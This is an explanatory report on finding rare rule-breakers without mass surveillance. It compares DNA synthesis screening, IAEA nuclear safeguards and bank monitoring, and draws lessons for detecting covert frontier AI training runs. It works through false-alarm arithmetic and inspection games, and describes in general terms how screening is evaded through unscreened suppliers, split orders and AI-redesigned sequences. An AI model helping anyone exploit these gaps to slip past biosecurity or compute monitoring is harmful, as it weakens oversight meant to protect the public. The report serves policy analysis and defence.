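# Detecting rogue actors without mass surveillance: lessons from DNA screening, nuclear safeguards and anti-money-laundering for covert AI training

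## Why is a rare offender hard to find without watching everyone?

Several long-running systems are designed to find rogue actors, meaning people, organisations or states that secretly break a rule or prepare to. Companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for material that could help someone build a biological weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body within the United Nations system, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Banks look for customers who launder the proceeds of crime. More recently, researchers have proposed similar checks for artificial intelligence to find covert training runs, in which someone hides the training of a frontier-scale AI model (one about as powerful as the best in existence) from those entitled to know of it.

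In all of these systems, offenders are few and hide among a much larger number of people who do nearly the same things for lawful reasons. Mass surveillance, the obvious remedy, collects detailed information on a whole population without suspicion of the individuals in it. This intrudes on people's privacy. It also works less well than one might expect, because offenders are so rare that even a test that seldom errs will flag mostly innocent people when applied to everyone.

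### Lone individuals, covert organisations and cheating states

How hard an offender is to find depends partly on whether it is an individual, an organisation or a state. A lone individual has no payroll and no accomplices who might talk, and may need only one ordinary-looking purchase. A covert organisation has to pay people and move money, so it leaves more traces, though it can set up front companies to explain them. A cheating state has laboratories and secrecy laws and can turn inspectors away at the border, but it is one of only about 200 states, all of them known.

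Nuclear safeguards were designed to monitor states. They are the inspections, measurements and analysis by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the agency applied them in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Anti-money-laundering rules developed mainly to counter drug traffickers and other covert organisations. Governments later extended them to terrorist finance, where the sums can be small and the offender may be one person. DNA screening mainly guards against an individual or small group that cannot make the material without a commercial supplier, since a state with its own synthesis machines need not place an order. A covert frontier training run would take far more computing power than a lone individual can buy, so the likely offenders are organisations and states.

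### Checking a purchase instead of a person

The alternative to mass surveillance is to check one narrow act at a chokepoint, meaning a good or service that offenders need and few suppliers provide. The checker can then ignore almost everything else people do.

A DNA supplier compares each ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It may also screen customers by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate purpose for the purchase. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors count and measure the material to check the declaration. The agency also looks for undeclared work, using evidence such as satellite images and dust samples from the sites its inspectors visit.

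A bank identifies each customer when the account opens, a form of customer screening called know-your-customer (KYC), and then monitors transactions for odd patterns. If a customer's conduct looks suspect, the bank must send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report. AI compute monitoring is still mostly a proposal. It would track compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one scheme for a pause between the United States and China, in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

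These chokepoints vary considerably in how many people they cover. Few people ever order synthetic DNA, but nearly every adult in a rich country has a bank account, so transaction monitoring comes uncomfortably close to mass surveillance even though it starts from a commercial service.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report to the US government on data mining and behavioural surveillance, gives one reason to prefer checks on purchases. It separates evidence of capability, such as training and the purchase of suspect items, from evidence of intent, such as whom a person talks to, which groups they support and what they read. The Council considered collecting evidence of intent far more intrusive. Screening a DNA sequence looks only at capability, but customer screening also looks at intent to some extent, because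 the supplier asks what an order is for.

In the same report, the Council judges automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". With no chokepoint to start from, software combs large databases for any anomalous pattern that might indicate a plot. Ordinary people do anomalous things all the time, such as travelling to new places, making unusually large withdrawals and telephoning strangers. Adding more data can make this worse, because the more characteristics an analyst considers together, the more likely any given person's combination is to look unusual.

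Credit card companies successfully detect fraud by automated pattern-matching, but the National Research Council points out that they have plenty of confirmed frauds to learn from and can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Counterterrorism analysts have few confirmed cases, and their false alarms are much harder to correct. The Council did see value in searching for specific patterns known from earlier plots, or in starting from a person already under suspicion, as long as humans make the decisions.

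### The arithmetic of false alerts

Four quantities describe how such a check performs. The *base rate* is the share of offenders among all those checked. The *detection probability* is the chance that the check flags a real violation. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the check flags, and the *false share of alerts* is the share of flagged cases that are innocent. People often confuse the last two, but they can differ greatly. A check with a false positive rate of 1% can have a false share of alerts above 99%.

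Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects them. Write *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection probability and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

true share of alerts = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

and the false share of alerts is one minus that. The top of the fraction stands for flagged offenders and the bottom for everyone flagged. When offenders are very rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to 1, so the false alerts swamp the true ones unless *F* is tiny as well.

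*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses a medical example to show how badly people judge the odds by intuition when a condition is rare. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare the disease is and putting that chance at 99%.

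Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alerts would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

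Suppose a company has one million customers, ten of whom are offenders, and uses a check with a detection probability of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The check flags 9 of the 10 offenders, but also about 10,000 of the 999,990 innocent customers. An investigator who worked through the alerts would clear roughly 1,100 innocent customers for every offender found. Raising the detection probability to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

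Suppose the company runs a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, on everyone the first flagged. The second check would flag 90% of the 9 remaining offenders, or about 8, and 1% of the 10,000 innocent customers, or about 100, which is a workable caseload. A third independent check would leave about 7 offenders and one innocent customer, but by then the checks would have missed about 3 of the original 10 offenders.

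The number of parties screened can matter as much as the number of checks. If two sites on a list of 200 large computing sites host covert training runs, applying the first check once to each site, with the same error rates, yields on average 1.8 true alerts and 2 false ones, so about half the alerts are true.

| Population checked | Offenders | Checks | True alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
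|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 customers | 10 | 1 | 9 | about 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 customers | 10 | 2, independent | about 8 | about 100 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 customers | 10 | 3, independent | about 7 | about 1 | 12% |
| 200 computing sites | 2 | 1 | about 2 | about 2 | 52% |

An inspectorate could visit four sites, but the example is optimistic. It assumes that both covert sites are on the list, and a site missing from the list won't be checked. Even if both are listed, there is a 19% chance that at least one escapes detection. The figure of two covert sites in 200 is also made up, since nobody knows the true base rate.

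The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through similar numbers to assess whether the US Department of Energy should give polygraph tests to staff at its laboratories. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it believed any polygraph to be. When set to catch most of the spies, the test catches 8 and wrongly fails 1,598 loyal employees. Requiring stronger signs of deception before failing anyone cuts the false alarms to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass. Any threshold that catches more spies also fails more loyal employees, and the committee advised against relying on the test for staff screening.

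If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half of them were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold, compared with between 0.5% and 5% among the 10,000 employees. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate affects the ratio of false alarms to true ones far more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold. Chokepoints therefore have a statistical advantage as well as a privacy one. If offenders have to pass through a chokepoint and most other people have no reason to, the base rate is higher among the people checked there than in the whole population.

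### Why second checks disappoint

The drop from 10,000 false alerts to 100 requires the two checks to be independent, meaning that once we know whether a customer is an offender, the result of one check doesn't help predict the result of the other. Real checks are seldom independent. A customer flagged by the first check for an odd address or an incomplete file still has that problem when the second reviewer opens the case. If the second check clears 90% of the innocent customers flagged by the first, instead of 99%, 1,000 false alerts remain. If it applies the same rule to the same data, all 10,000 remain.

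Checks that look separate can share errors if they rely on the same bad data. The National Research Council warned in its 2008 report that when officials link several databases, the combined records tend to be about as accurate as the worst of them. An error in one file can then affect every check that uses it.

Repeated checks also tend to miss the same offenders, because someone who has prepared a convincing story for one reviewer can use it on the next. Robert Hanssen, an agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, spied for years before his arrest. The National Research Council judged that three polygraph tests over 15 years of spying would probably have failed to expose him. Repeating a test adds little if whatever let a spy pass the first time remains.

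Medicine handles this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, which is usually more invasive or expensive. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up. A flagged data centre or DNA order is easier to follow up, since an inspector can visit the site and a supplier can ask the buyer's institution about the project. A new check is only as useful as the information it adds to existing checks, so a mediocre test that looks at something different may be more useful than a good one that repeats what the reviewer already knows.

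A defender can also take a middle course between acting on every alert and ignoring them all, by waiting for some time after an alert before acting on it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies, which suit a slow offence better than a quick one.

### Nobody knows how many offenders the checks miss

Investigators can estimate how many alerts are false by checking a sample of flagged cases. Missed offenders are harder to count, because someone has to find them among the people the system did not flag. In the example of a million customers, the one missed offender would be among some 990,000 unflagged customers, and an auditor who examined 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the offender.

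The National Research Council's 2008 report suggested a few partial remedies for finding the cases a detection system misses. Reviewers can examine a sample of unflagged cases, which works well for airport baggage because people often pack forbidden items by mistake and a search settles the question. For terrorists, the Council called the prospect of finding misses this way remote. Testers can also plant artificial cases and see whether the system flags them. Such a red-team test, an authorised attempt to get past a safeguard to measure how well it works, gives a measured detection probability, but only for the kinds of offence the testers thought of.

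The number of offenders caught is a poor measure of how many there are or how closely anyone is checking. Nine arrests could come from a vigilant inspector with ten offenders to find or a lax one with ninety. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, model an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only the number of detected offenders. When several levels of effort would produce the same number, the authority cannot get the agent to supply more than the lowest of them, so enforcement can end up too weak without the figures showing it. Any body that delegates its checks to private firms, as governments do with banks, faces this problem in practice.

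### When the risk of detection deters

A check can be useful even if it misses a good many violations, provided that the risk of detection persuades would-be offenders to comply. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory that grew out of Cold War work on arms control, states when this happens. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version. Set the payoff from compliance at zero. A party that cheats and escapes detection gains *G*, and a party that cheats and gets caught loses *L*. With detection probability *D*, cheating is worth (1 − *D*)*G* − *DL* on average. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

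*D* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the inspector needs a detection probability above 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 10% is enough.

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to fare dodgers on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge once the chance of a ticket check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, inspectors need to check just more than one passenger in twenty.

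Gan calculates the chance of detection needed to deter a country that has agreed to pause AI development from secretly advancing. With an assumed gain of 0.7 and an assumed loss of 1.5, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, which is hard to accept if one success could be disastrous. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate down to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan stresses that the payoffs are illustrative, so the 32% is not an estimate of what a real agreement would need.

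False alarms are one of several things that can raise the requirement, because they make compliance less attractive. If honest parties face a false alarm with probability *F*, and each alarm reduces their payoff by *c*, the condition in Avenhaus becomes *D* > (*G* + *cF*)/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold was 10% without false alarms. If one honest party in five suffers a false alarm that reduces its payoff by 2, the threshold rises to 14%.

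Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, study inspections where the inspector must detect a violation within a critical time for the agreement to serve its purpose. In Gan's example, computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. The time available for detection falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years, and the monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles.

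A larger *L* lowers the threshold, but a heavier penalty need not reduce offending, because it also lets inspectors relax if they respond to offenders. The economist Gary Becker argued for something close to saving on inspectors by raising the penalty. As Spengler recounts, the political scientist George Tsebelis replied that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection is fixed from outside. An inspector who can commit credibly to a policy is better off. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, parties that don't know the inspector's plan sometimes cheat, but they comply once the inspector has announced a sufficiently strict policy and they believe it. This is in some tension with the usual instinct to keep detection methods secret.

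The threat of capture does not deter someone who is indifferent to it. If the loss from capture, *L*, is zero, the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) equals 1, so only certain detection removes the incentive. An attacker who wants notoriety or martyrdom may count capture as a benefit, in which case *L* is negative and no detection probability is high enough. Governments usually have much to lose, as do companies with assets and staff. Lone individuals are the most likely to be indifferent to capture or to welcome it. A check aimed at them has to stop the act itself, as a DNA supplier does by refusing to ship a suspect order, so it protects only when it detects the attempt.

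## How does DNA synthesis screening find a dangerous order?

A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. The sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four building blocks, or nucleotides. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The guide, written by employees of a funder of DNA screening projects, considers more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and finds none as promising as DNA synthesis. Unlike a pipette seller, a DNA supplier learns what the buyer wants to make as well as who the buyer is.

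### From order to refusal

The supplier first checks a customer when they open an account. It collects their name, institution, email address and shipping address, and looks for the name on government sanctions lists. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024, issued by the US government, the UK government, an industry body called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and the International Organization for Standardization. All four call for an identity check on every customer and a closer check on anyone who orders a sequence of concern. For those orders, the UK government and the consortium also ask for government-issued identification, which the other two do not mention.

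Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern. Most orders match nothing and go into production. If the software flags an order, an employee checks whether the customer works in the life sciences, whether the institution is real, and whether the project needs that sequence. The evidence may include publications, grants, permits or the signature of a biosafety officer, who oversees hazardous biological work at a university or company. The employee then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. If the concern remains, the supplier can report the customer to the authorities.

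This last judgement can be difficult. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers asked to describe their purpose often write just "research purposes". Even a detailed answer may not help much, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. Carter and colleagues work with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. With IBBIS's order forms, suppliers can rely on approval by the customer's own institution. Because some well-regarded laboratories have no formal approval process, customers can provide other evidence instead, such as past publications or business plans.

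A supplier may also never deal with the person who will use the DNA, because resellers in some countries collect orders and pass them to a manufacturer abroad. The guidance asks resellers to confirm that they check their own customers, but this relies on them identifying themselves as resellers. Carter and colleagues consider the handling of resellers the least developed part of customer screening.

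### Why harmless genes look dangerous

Much of a dangerous organism's DNA is harmless. A bacterium that causes disease feeds itself and copies its DNA with much the same genes as its harmless relatives. Laboratories also use pieces of viral DNA as tools. For example, many ordinary experiments use a genetic switch from cytomegalovirus, a common human virus.

Rules can exclude some of these matches. Under the US government's 2024 framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises it, a sequence was of concern if its best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless it was identical to a sequence found in an unregulated organism.

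Chance matches are rare if the software compares long enough stretches of DNA. Each position can hold one of four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible stretches of 30 letters. If software compared 67 million random 30-letter stretches with a list of a billion, it would find about 0.06 matches on average. There are only about a billion possible stretches of 15 letters, so chance matches would be very common at that length. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* warned in 2019 that alerts based on single short sequences can produce high false positive rates.

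Screeners handle matches caused by shared ancestry or borrowed parts differently, by curating the list. SecureDNA is a free screening system that grew out of a project launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Its developers divide each known hazard into short stretches, search public databases for the same stretches in harmless organisms, and delete any they find. The list then contains only stretches found in the hazard and its close relatives.

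To decide which database entries were harmless, the developers used how the organisms were related, keywords in the entries' descriptions, and the share of each entry that matched a hazard. This method is only as reliable as the databases, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) notes that they include many sequences with wrong or ambiguous labels.

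Other tools keep doubtful matches but give them a lower grade. IBBIS's free tool lowers a match's grade if the sequence also appears in a list of benign sequences, and a tool from the research company Battelle sorts matches into five levels of risk. The levels are not standardised across tools, so a supplier that changes tools has to relearn what they mean.

Suppliers have a financial reason to want fewer false alarms. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the US government invited comments on its screening guidance, many respondents named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, because it takes expert staff.

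### The SecureDNA trial on real orders

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. These contained 67 million base pairs, the letters of double-stranded DNA, of which about 61 million were for biological research and 6 million for storing digital files. SecureDNA compares orders with its list in encrypted form, so the researchers could test it without seeing the suppliers' confidential sequences.

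The system flagged 0.91% of the sequences, which means that it would have warned the supplier but allowed the order. It denied 0.41%. The researchers also counted the matches that curation had removed, so the effect of curation can be seen in the results:

| Result | Sequences per 1,000 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| No match | 960 |
| Match only with stretches removed by curation | 26 |
| Flagged: a common laboratory part | 4 to 5 |
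| Flagged: an unregulated human virus, or a harmless part of a regulated microbe | 4 to 5 |
| Denied | 4 |

Without curation, about 40 sequences in 1,000 would have matched something on the list. With it, about 13 did.

Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms. They traced the sequences that SecureDNA flagged or denied, and every one came from a listed hazard or a closely related pathogen. DNA ordered for data storage encodes files and has no biological function, so it could match a hazard only by coincidence, and none of those orders set off an alarm.

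In this trial, an alarm counted as false only if the sequence had no real relation to the hazard it matched. Denying a vaccine laboratory's order for part of a virus it has permission to study would therefore count as correct. For the other systems that look for rogue actors, the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases flagged. Suppliers had already made all the DNA in the trial for real customers, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. If every customer in the trial was innocent, then by this second definition every alert was false and the false positive rate for denials was 0.41%.

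Better sequence software can't distinguish a licensed laboratory from an attacker, since both may order the same sequence. A second sequence tool would probably flag most of the orders the first one flagged, so screening the customer is a more useful second check.

Few orders may need this second check. Many denied sequences seemed to be variants of one gene ordered by a single customer, so Baum and colleagues estimate that SecureDNA would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. To avoid most of those denials, they propose that a biosafety officer issue a laboratory with a digital certificate listing the hazards it may work with. SecureDNA would then allow the laboratory's orders for those hazards and notify the officer.

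The trial measured alarms on ordinary orders, so it gives no estimate of how many dangerous orders SecureDNA would miss. The developers tested that separately, with sequences from every species on the US, European and Australia Group control lists. (The Australia Group is an association of governments that coordinates export controls.)

### How the screening tools compare

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has compared several screening tools on the same sequences. It built a test set from current screening recommendations and sent it to the tools' developers without the answers (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). Every tool had a sensitivity, or detection probability, above 95%, so each missed fewer than one in twenty sequences of concern. Every tool also had an accuracy above 97%, which is the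 share of all sequences, harmful and harmless, that it classified correctly.

In most disagreements, only one tool differed from the rest. Laird and colleagues traced the disagreements to different definitions of a sequence of concern or different methods. The participants, who included the makers of SecureDNA and the IBBIS tool, therefore agree on most of what a basic check should catch.

This test measured baseline performance, so it provides little evidence about how well the tools detect disguised sequences. The accuracy figure also can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for real orders, because test sets contain far more hazards than a supplier's usual orders do. A tool that wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary orders would produce 30 false alarms in every 1,000, compared with SecureDNA's four denials.

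### Checking the customer

Checking the customer costs much more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about £0.53 for the sequence check on a flagged order and about £73 for the customer check. If SecureDNA denied 100 orders a day, investigating them at £73 each would cost about £2.7 million a year worldwide. That is small for an entire industry, though less selective software would raise the bill. A supplier that skips the checks saves its whole share.

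Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could make customer checks cheaper. They based 41 customer profiles on real researchers and gave each a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Twenty-seven of the researchers were academics or industry scientists who had worked on such sequences, or whose institutions had. Seven had worked only on other sequences, and seven belonged to institutions on a US government list of restricted parties.

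For each profile, the screener had to verify the customer's affiliation, type of institution and email domain. The screener also had to search sanctions lists and look for relevant earlier work. The researchers ran five AI models, each with web search alone and then with scientific and sanctions databases as well. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had experience screening customers, did the same work by hand.

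The best AI configuration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra databases, passed 89.8% of the tests, and the human screeners passed 79.7%. These are averages over four measures, most of which concern the quality of the sources and the relevance of the work found. The AI scored 90.2% and the human screeners 89.0% on raising the right flags, which matters most for security. With only 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences in flag accuracy of at least 10 to 14 percentage points. The researchers also spent far more effort on refining the AI's instructions than on training the human screeners.

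Each customer required four decisions about whether to raise a flag, so a screener who was right on 90% of decisions would make at least one mistake on about a third of customers if the errors were independent. The share would be lower if errors cluster on difficult customers, as they probably do.

Using AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and the time from 15.6 minutes to 2.5. Of the $1.18, $1.08 paid for a person to review the AI's findings and make a decision. IFP puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, so a check by hand would add 7% to 20% to the price and an AI-assisted one less than 2%. Neither the $14.04 nor the $1.18 covers asking the customer for more documents, which may partly explain why both are so far below £73.

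Almost all of the profiles described real researchers with a public record of their work, but a rogue actor may present a false identity. Acelas and colleagues tried one fabricated customer as a small additional test. All ten AI configurations noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a fabricated institution as genuine. The team recommends that AI gather the information and a person continue to decide whether to ship.

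### Orders that escape screening

Some suppliers don't screen at all. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites experts who estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The source of this number is unclear. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium monitor 80% of global DNA synthesis, so the 20% may be the market share of companies outside the consortium. If so, it could be too high, because some of those companies screen, or too low, because some members may screen badly. Rose and colleagues noted in 2024 that the consortium audited its members' screening only when they joined.

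Screening is much less effective if a rogue actor can tell which suppliers screen. If 80% of orders are screened and screening catches 95% of dangerous ones, a dangerous order placed at random has a 76% chance of being detected, but one placed with a supplier known not to screen has no chance. The IFP guide reports modelling of this problem, done with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which raising coverage from 10% of suppliers to 20% achieves very little, while the benefit rises quickly above 50% or 60%. The guide's target is 80%.

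IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The comparison works best for offenders who fear arrest, as car thieves generally do.

Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, bypass the supplier. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines are improving, and IFP expects them to make longer sequences and become more common. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines far more easily than add it to thousands already in use. As of its June 2026 guide, IFP knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

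Short pieces of DNA are harder to screen than whole genes. A short piece reveals less about its purpose, and up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA, so more suppliers have to take part. SecureDNA can check pieces down to 30 base pairs with few false alarms, but a customer may divide an order among several suppliers, none of which sees the whole. Banks face the same problem when customers divide a large payment into small ones. Work has begun on a shared clearing house for DNA orders, but suppliers will need a way to compare orders without revealing their customers' secrets.

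Software that looks for familiar sequences may not recognise AI-designed proteins, because AI tools can propose new sequences for a protein with a known function. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes a Microsoft-led project on this weakness. The team included developers of several screening tools, and *Science* published the results in October 2025. According to IFP, the study found that AI design tools from about 2023 could already rewrite sequences of concern in forms that screening tools missed.

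The developers have since updated their tools. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep their function, which suggests that many of the sequences the tools missed would not have worked either. IFP therefore ranks AI-designed proteins below the more basic problem of suppliers that do not screen, but expects the margin of safety to shrink as AI improves.

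### Tests of the suppliers themselves

A screening tool works only if the supplier installs it and acts on its results. Red-team tests of suppliers have been less encouraging than NIST's comparison of tools. IFP describes a 2025 study in which researchers placed test orders and concluded that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed the study's methods.

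IFP reports that several unpublished tests, all involving industry and government, also found screening across the industry inadequate against a determined actor. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, ran one with help from the IFP guide's authors. It was an end-to-end stress test, which examines a supplier's whole process from order to shipment rather than the software alone. The same authors reviewed the evidence from two more tests, carried out in 2023 and 2024.

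The testers have withheld the details to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot calculate a detection probability for the industry or tell whether it is improving. The clearest lesson concerned the US government's 2024 framework, which let suppliers simply declare that they screened. Later tests found that some suppliers that had declared this did not screen well enough.

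### The US policy of November 2026

The government replaced that framework on 5 November 2026 with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. ("Nucleic acid" covers DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns for wider screening, describes the policy's main terms in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

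Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework initially set the threshold at 200. The supplier must also verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years, which reduces customers' privacy. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST will check.

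NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run red-team tests of tools and suppliers. This addresses the main weakness of the 2024 framework, although NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and suppliers must report any concerns they can't resolve. The FBI's workload will depend heavily on what NIST counts as a flagged order. If it counted every order that SecureDNA would deny, the worldwide total might approach 100 a day, nearly all from legitimate laboratories.

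Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027.

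Scientists have given the policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, gives the views of three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the SecureDNA paper, said that the policy would make misuse harder, but he criticised some of its wording as vague. He also saw a weakness in the 50-nucleotide threshold, because a buyer could order shorter pieces or divide an order. He objected that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, although he hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Screening everyone would do more to stop skilled people acting alone, who are unlikely to hold a federal grant.

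Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for old machines. She also worried that a focus on synthetic DNA neglects other ways to create a dangerous pathogen. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

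The policy is also somewhat in tension with IFP's advice against public lists of suppliers that screen, which help a rogue actor avoid those suppliers. Grant holders who may buy only from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified. This would be much less of a problem if the law required every supplier to screen.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federally funded research. Neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November 2026. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the customer is, and to pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce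 it.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require all suppliers that sell to US customers to screen orders, and would also require audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Many of the affected companies want such a law because they now compete with rivals that save money by not screening. In June 2026, leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers.

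Britain relies on guidance. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, recommends checking both the sequence and the customer, and the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. The benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, and there is little evidence about that.

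The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers in the European Union to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need for the product. The act was still a draft in July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. New Zealand has also introduced legislation on screening.

US rules may spread screening abroad sooner than foreign laws do. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want to sell in the American market have a commercial reason to meet American requirements. This has happened at least once under the 2024 framework. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants.

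## How do nuclear safeguards find what a state hides?

Unlike DNA suppliers, who have to judge customers they know little about, IAEA inspectors know whom they are checking, because the agency makes its safeguards agreements with states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Every such state except South Sudan has joined the treaty, according to a paper on the future of safeguards from Harvard University's Belfer Center.

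IAEA safeguards are designed to monitor states, not to find individuals. If a technician stole plutonium, the state's own guards and police would have to catch the thief. Inspectors might notice the loss, but they would ask the government to explain it.

A state that secretly wants a bomb can take material from a plant that inspectors already visit, or make it in a plant they don't know about. Inspectors can detect missing material by measuring what the state has declared, and statisticians understand the error rates of this method well. To find an undeclared plant, inspectors have to search for it, and nobody knows how likely they are to succeed.

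### How much missing material matters, and how soon

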